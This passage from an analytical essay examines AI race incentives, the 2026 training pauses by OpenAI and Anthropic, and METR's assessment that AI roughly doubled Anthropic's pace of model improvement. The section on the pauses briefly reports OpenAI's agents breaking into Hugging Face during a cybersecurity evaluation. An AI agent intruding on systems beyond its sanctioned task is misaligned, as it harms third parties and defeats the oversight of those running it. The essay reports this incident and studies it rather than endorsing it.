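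Suppose racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, because the winner takes the whole market. Racing is then worth 4 − 3p, which is one more than holding back, whatever p is. Reassurance that the other side will hold back no longer helps, and only a penalty for racing would change the choice. Vinge assumed AI was like this. Someone who thinks winning the race might kill the winner too would put AI in the first group.

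### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as METR later reported. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

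Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

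Other companies carried on, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, within a week of the news of OpenAI's second pause. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, although he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. By mid-November, OpenAI also had a newer model, GPT-6.2.

The pauses are evidence that a leading company can sometimes stop despite competition. They are weak evidence that companies could stop for long, because each pause followed a specific safety failure and covered only one company. None tested whether rivals would hold back together for years.

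### Slowing down and stopping

On his blog, Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that a slowdown would achieve little if an intelligence explosion is possible. Halving the pace of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but only a complete halt would prevent it. Smith thinks people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but he doesn't believe they could halt it.

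He is right that a delay leaves the outcome possible, but he treats the extra years as if nobody could use them. During a five-year delay, governments could learn to monitor large computer clusters, or an accident could make a halt much more popular. A delay might also set developers back less than planned, since chips would keep improving. If training stopped for two years while computing power per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, developers could then buy 2.25 times as much for the same money. At the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, that would recover only about six months of the two years.

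Fast software adaptation makes AGI harder to prevent because it leaves less time for something to stop it. Suppose each year brings a 2% chance of a war, ban or other event that ends the work for good. If AGI is ten years away, it has about an 82% chance of arriving. If it is fifty years away, the chance is about 36%. Faster progress raises the probability, but any yearly risk above zero keeps it below 100%.

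Better software also weakens the most obvious form of control, a limit on the computing power used to train one model. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a system that takes 100 units to train today will take about 33 units in one year and 1.2 in four. A fixed limit of 50 units would block that system now but allow it within a year. To keep blocking it, governments would have to lower the limit every year, and by the fourth year they would be regulating training runs as small as 1.2 units.

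## Whether AI is speeding up its own development, 2026

How fast governments would have to tighten a limit on computing power depends partly on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Outsiders see little of this, because AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks of work with the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration by October 2026 was probably due to AI.

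### What METR measured

METR's team held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal records of benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. The interviews also left out some particularly sensitive topics.

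The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate relies on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, though he admits someone could argue this from the public models alone. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the unreleased models also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical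 document Anthropic published with that model. However, a few models at the end of a short record can change its slope a great deal, and nobody outside Anthropic can retest these.

The choice of method matters even more. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 could be misleading. Overall, METR judges that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

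All these figures concern well-specified tasks, because an index needs checkable answers. METR warns that it may have overestimated the acceleration for this reason, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

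### How METR attributed the change to AI

METR initially expected little acceleration. Ideas get harder to find, and past progress depended on growing computation, so a faster pace would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. The obvious alternative explanation for faster progress was that training computation had begun growing faster, but METR was confident that it had not. Training runs may still have grown several-fold during the year, but if they grew as much in earlier years, their growth can't explain a faster pace.

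AI's help with AI development had clearly grown. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one.

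The public cannot check this guess because Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for the attribution, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. The remaining support is evidence from staff and an argument by elimination, which is reliable only if it covers the plausible alternatives. Better training data, better recruits or one lucky discovery could all speed up progress without any speed-up in training computation.

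The evidence from staff is hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that METR thought did not adequately support the report's conclusions. It objected to the survey's sample size and wording, among other things.

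Such numbers are also stronger claims than they seem. Anthropic's staff had earlier reported becoming about four times as productive. On the most straightforward reading, described in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would mean Anthropic was equally willing to keep its AI or give it up in exchange for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

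Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports, but it can overstate productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note published by METR, Kwa (2026) argued that the figure still implies a researcher's output more than doubled, if new lines of code are as good as old ones. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code doubles output. If half the new lines are padding, output rises only about 1.6-fold. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

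Staff told METR that AI still sped up research much more by helping people than by working alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the finding in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further.

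### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. It acknowledged that readers must trust its judgement more than is ideal. Even before the removals, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the METR staff who saw all of it still disagreed among themselves.

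McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry if the evidence describes methods that work. It is a weaker reason for hiding how METR got from the evidence to 80%, although that reasoning may reveal the methods too. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a financial motive to appear to be moving fast. But a finding of rapid acceleration also brought the company closer to a threshold in its own safety rules, so it had a reason to play down its speed as well.

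### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's estimates rose during the autumn. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

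METR judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

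In September, by thezvi's account, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. In early November Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. It said there that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and Cotra summarises its two conditions:

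- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI doing AI R&D, rather than to faster growth in computation or other inputs.

Cotra thinks METR's findings already meet both conditions. The first condition is less certain than she suggests, because METR compared recent progress with an average over nineteen months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's best earlier stretch was 20% faster than that average, doubling the pace of that stretch would mean reaching 2.4 times the average. That figure is above METR's central estimate but inside its range. The policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects, which makes the condition easier to meet.

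McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to the policy. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward a model that can work as an AI researcher by March 2028, but this target doesn't measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research today.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra argues that doubling overall progress would require AI to speed up researchers far more than twofold. Her reasoning has three steps.

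Models improve partly through researchers' software discoveries and partly through training computation. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress has doubled from two units to four and computation still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Researchers need computers to run experiments, so their labour is only one input to better software. If labour and experimental computation matter equally and combine in the standard way, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling that pace by adding only labour would therefore take nine times as much labour.

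Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI would need to speed up researchers perhaps tenfold by late 2026. She compares this to every researcher at Anthropic living ten days for each day that passes outside.

The first two steps make her conclusion very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table shows the results of applying them to several values from METR's analyses, assuming that software and computation contributed equally before the change and that AI alone caused the change.

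| Overall pace, compared with before | Software progress needed | Speed-up of researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

A small error in the first column of the table leads to a large one in the last. If 1.4 is correct, AI would have had to make researchers only about three times as fast. Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate fits the staff's own figure of 12. This gives her estimate some support, but METR had good reasons to distrust those staff polls, and the table shows that the index is compatible with much smaller gains.

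### The case that spending explains the acceleration

*Hyperdimensional*, the newsletter of Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, reports doubts about the study from two other readers in the industry, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. They complained that the redactions left the study short of empirical rigour, and that Anthropic's capabilities seem to be growing because of its spending on computing power, which is growing even faster.

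METR's finding about training computation is only a partial answer. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that Anthropic also uses computation to run models that write software, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results. Every leading company has greatly increased the computation it spends on running models for this work since METR's baseline period. This spending doesn't count as training computation, so it could have grown much faster than before without contradicting METR's finding.

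Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts numbers on a related point. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D computation)^0.45

If AI makes researchers five times as productive but they have the same computers for experiments, software progress speeds up about 2.4-fold. With five times as many ideas to test, the company has a strong incentive to buy five times as much computation, which would make progress five times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and computation for the rest. Applying the same split to METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI's direct help. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half, and says the result doesn't depend on this particular formula.

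His argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to buy, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it bought. AI is also still an indirect cause in his argument, since the extra computers became worth buying only because AI had made researchers more productive. The distinction still matters for the future because, if every gain in AI's help needs a matching increase in computers, progress can go no faster than companies can pay for and install the chips.

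Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Most of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold. The growth of a total can speed up even when the growth of each part does not, which is a reason for caution about any index that combines companies or benchmarks.

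### Weak and strong recursion

Ball accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but disputes what follows from it. He uses the term "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, iron tools helped smiths make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened, even with people, since parents do not design their children's brains.

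Ball considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion in it or in anything the companies have published. He suspects that researchers very often write the specifications for the well-specified tasks, following goals set by managers.

This is a fair description of who was in charge at Anthropic in October 2026, but it doesn't tell us how fast progress can become. In the models of partial automation, research can go several times faster while people still do some of the tasks. If AI's share of the tasks keeps growing, weak recursion can accelerate for years before anyone would call it strong. The people who choose the tasks will eventually be the slowest part of the process, and then either they will limit its speed or the company will give that job to AI too.

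Ball thinks weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year than it ever has, and that the most capable systems could become considerably more dangerous. He wants outside evaluators inside the largest AI companies, audits, public reports of serious incidents, and laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, since companies also rely on AI to monitor other systems and do safety research.

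### Whether a doubled pace is an explosion

A pace that doubles once and then stays constant is not an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. METR's main figure compares an average before October 2025 with an average after it, so it can't show whether the pace jumped once or kept climbing. Suppose the index used to gain 10 points a year. It would gain 19 points in the year after October 2025 if the pace jumped to 19 and stayed there, or if the pace climbed evenly from 10 to 28.

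| Pace of the index, in points a year | Gain to October 2026 | Gain in the next six months | Gain in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 19, then sinks back to 10 over the next year | 19 | 8.4 | 14.5 |
| Jumps to 19 and stays there | 19 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Climbs evenly to 28 and keeps climbing | 19 | 16.3 | 37 |

The most useful next measurement would therefore be a repeat of this one in the spring of 2027. By then, a pace that kept climbing would be well ahead of a constant one. Telling a constant pace from a fading one would take longer, because after six months they differ by only about a point, and a single new model can add that much.

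The top row of the table shows what standard growth theory predicts if AI's help stops growing. In the growth equation used for AI research, suppose the returns parameter is 1 and research effort triples every year. If AI then triples effort once, on top of that trend, software progress is at first three times as fast as before. It slows to 1.6 times the old pace after six months and 1.3 times after a year, because the extra effort has used up the easier ideas. A pace that stays doubled for a year therefore suggests that AI's help grew throughout the year. METR's view that AI's contribution increased over time is consistent with this, as are the Slack polls, though the polls may be weak evidence.

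AI's growing help with its own development means that part of the feedback is already working. The feedback may still be too weak to raise the pace again, because some or all of the extra help goes into offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In an analysis that Anthropic redacted, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computation would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, and it considered even faster acceleration a significant risk. It was not confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it learned more.

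The boldest forecasts assume that progress will keep accelerating. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data on its internal research, quoted by thezvi, has Claude leading that research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both forecasts show how little time there may be if the trend continues, but they are weak evidence that it will, because one year of faster progress is equally compatible with the other two rows of the table.

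The cause of a higher reading in 2027 would still be uncertain. The pace could rise because Anthropic had bought research computers much faster than before. AI's own work would be the more likely cause if research computation had stayed on its earlier trend. Besides the index, outsiders would need to know how much the company spent on experiments and on running AI researchers, and those are the kinds of figures Anthropic has been least willing to publish.

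Researchers can check public records of discoveries without a company's permission. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used such records in a note for METR to examine whether language models had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Of these fields, algorithms is the closest to AI research. Counting discoveries also tests AI on results that people wanted, which a benchmark can only approximate. But the counts lag behind what companies can do, because companies keep their best models internal for a time, and a company that finds a better way to train models has every reason to keep it secret.
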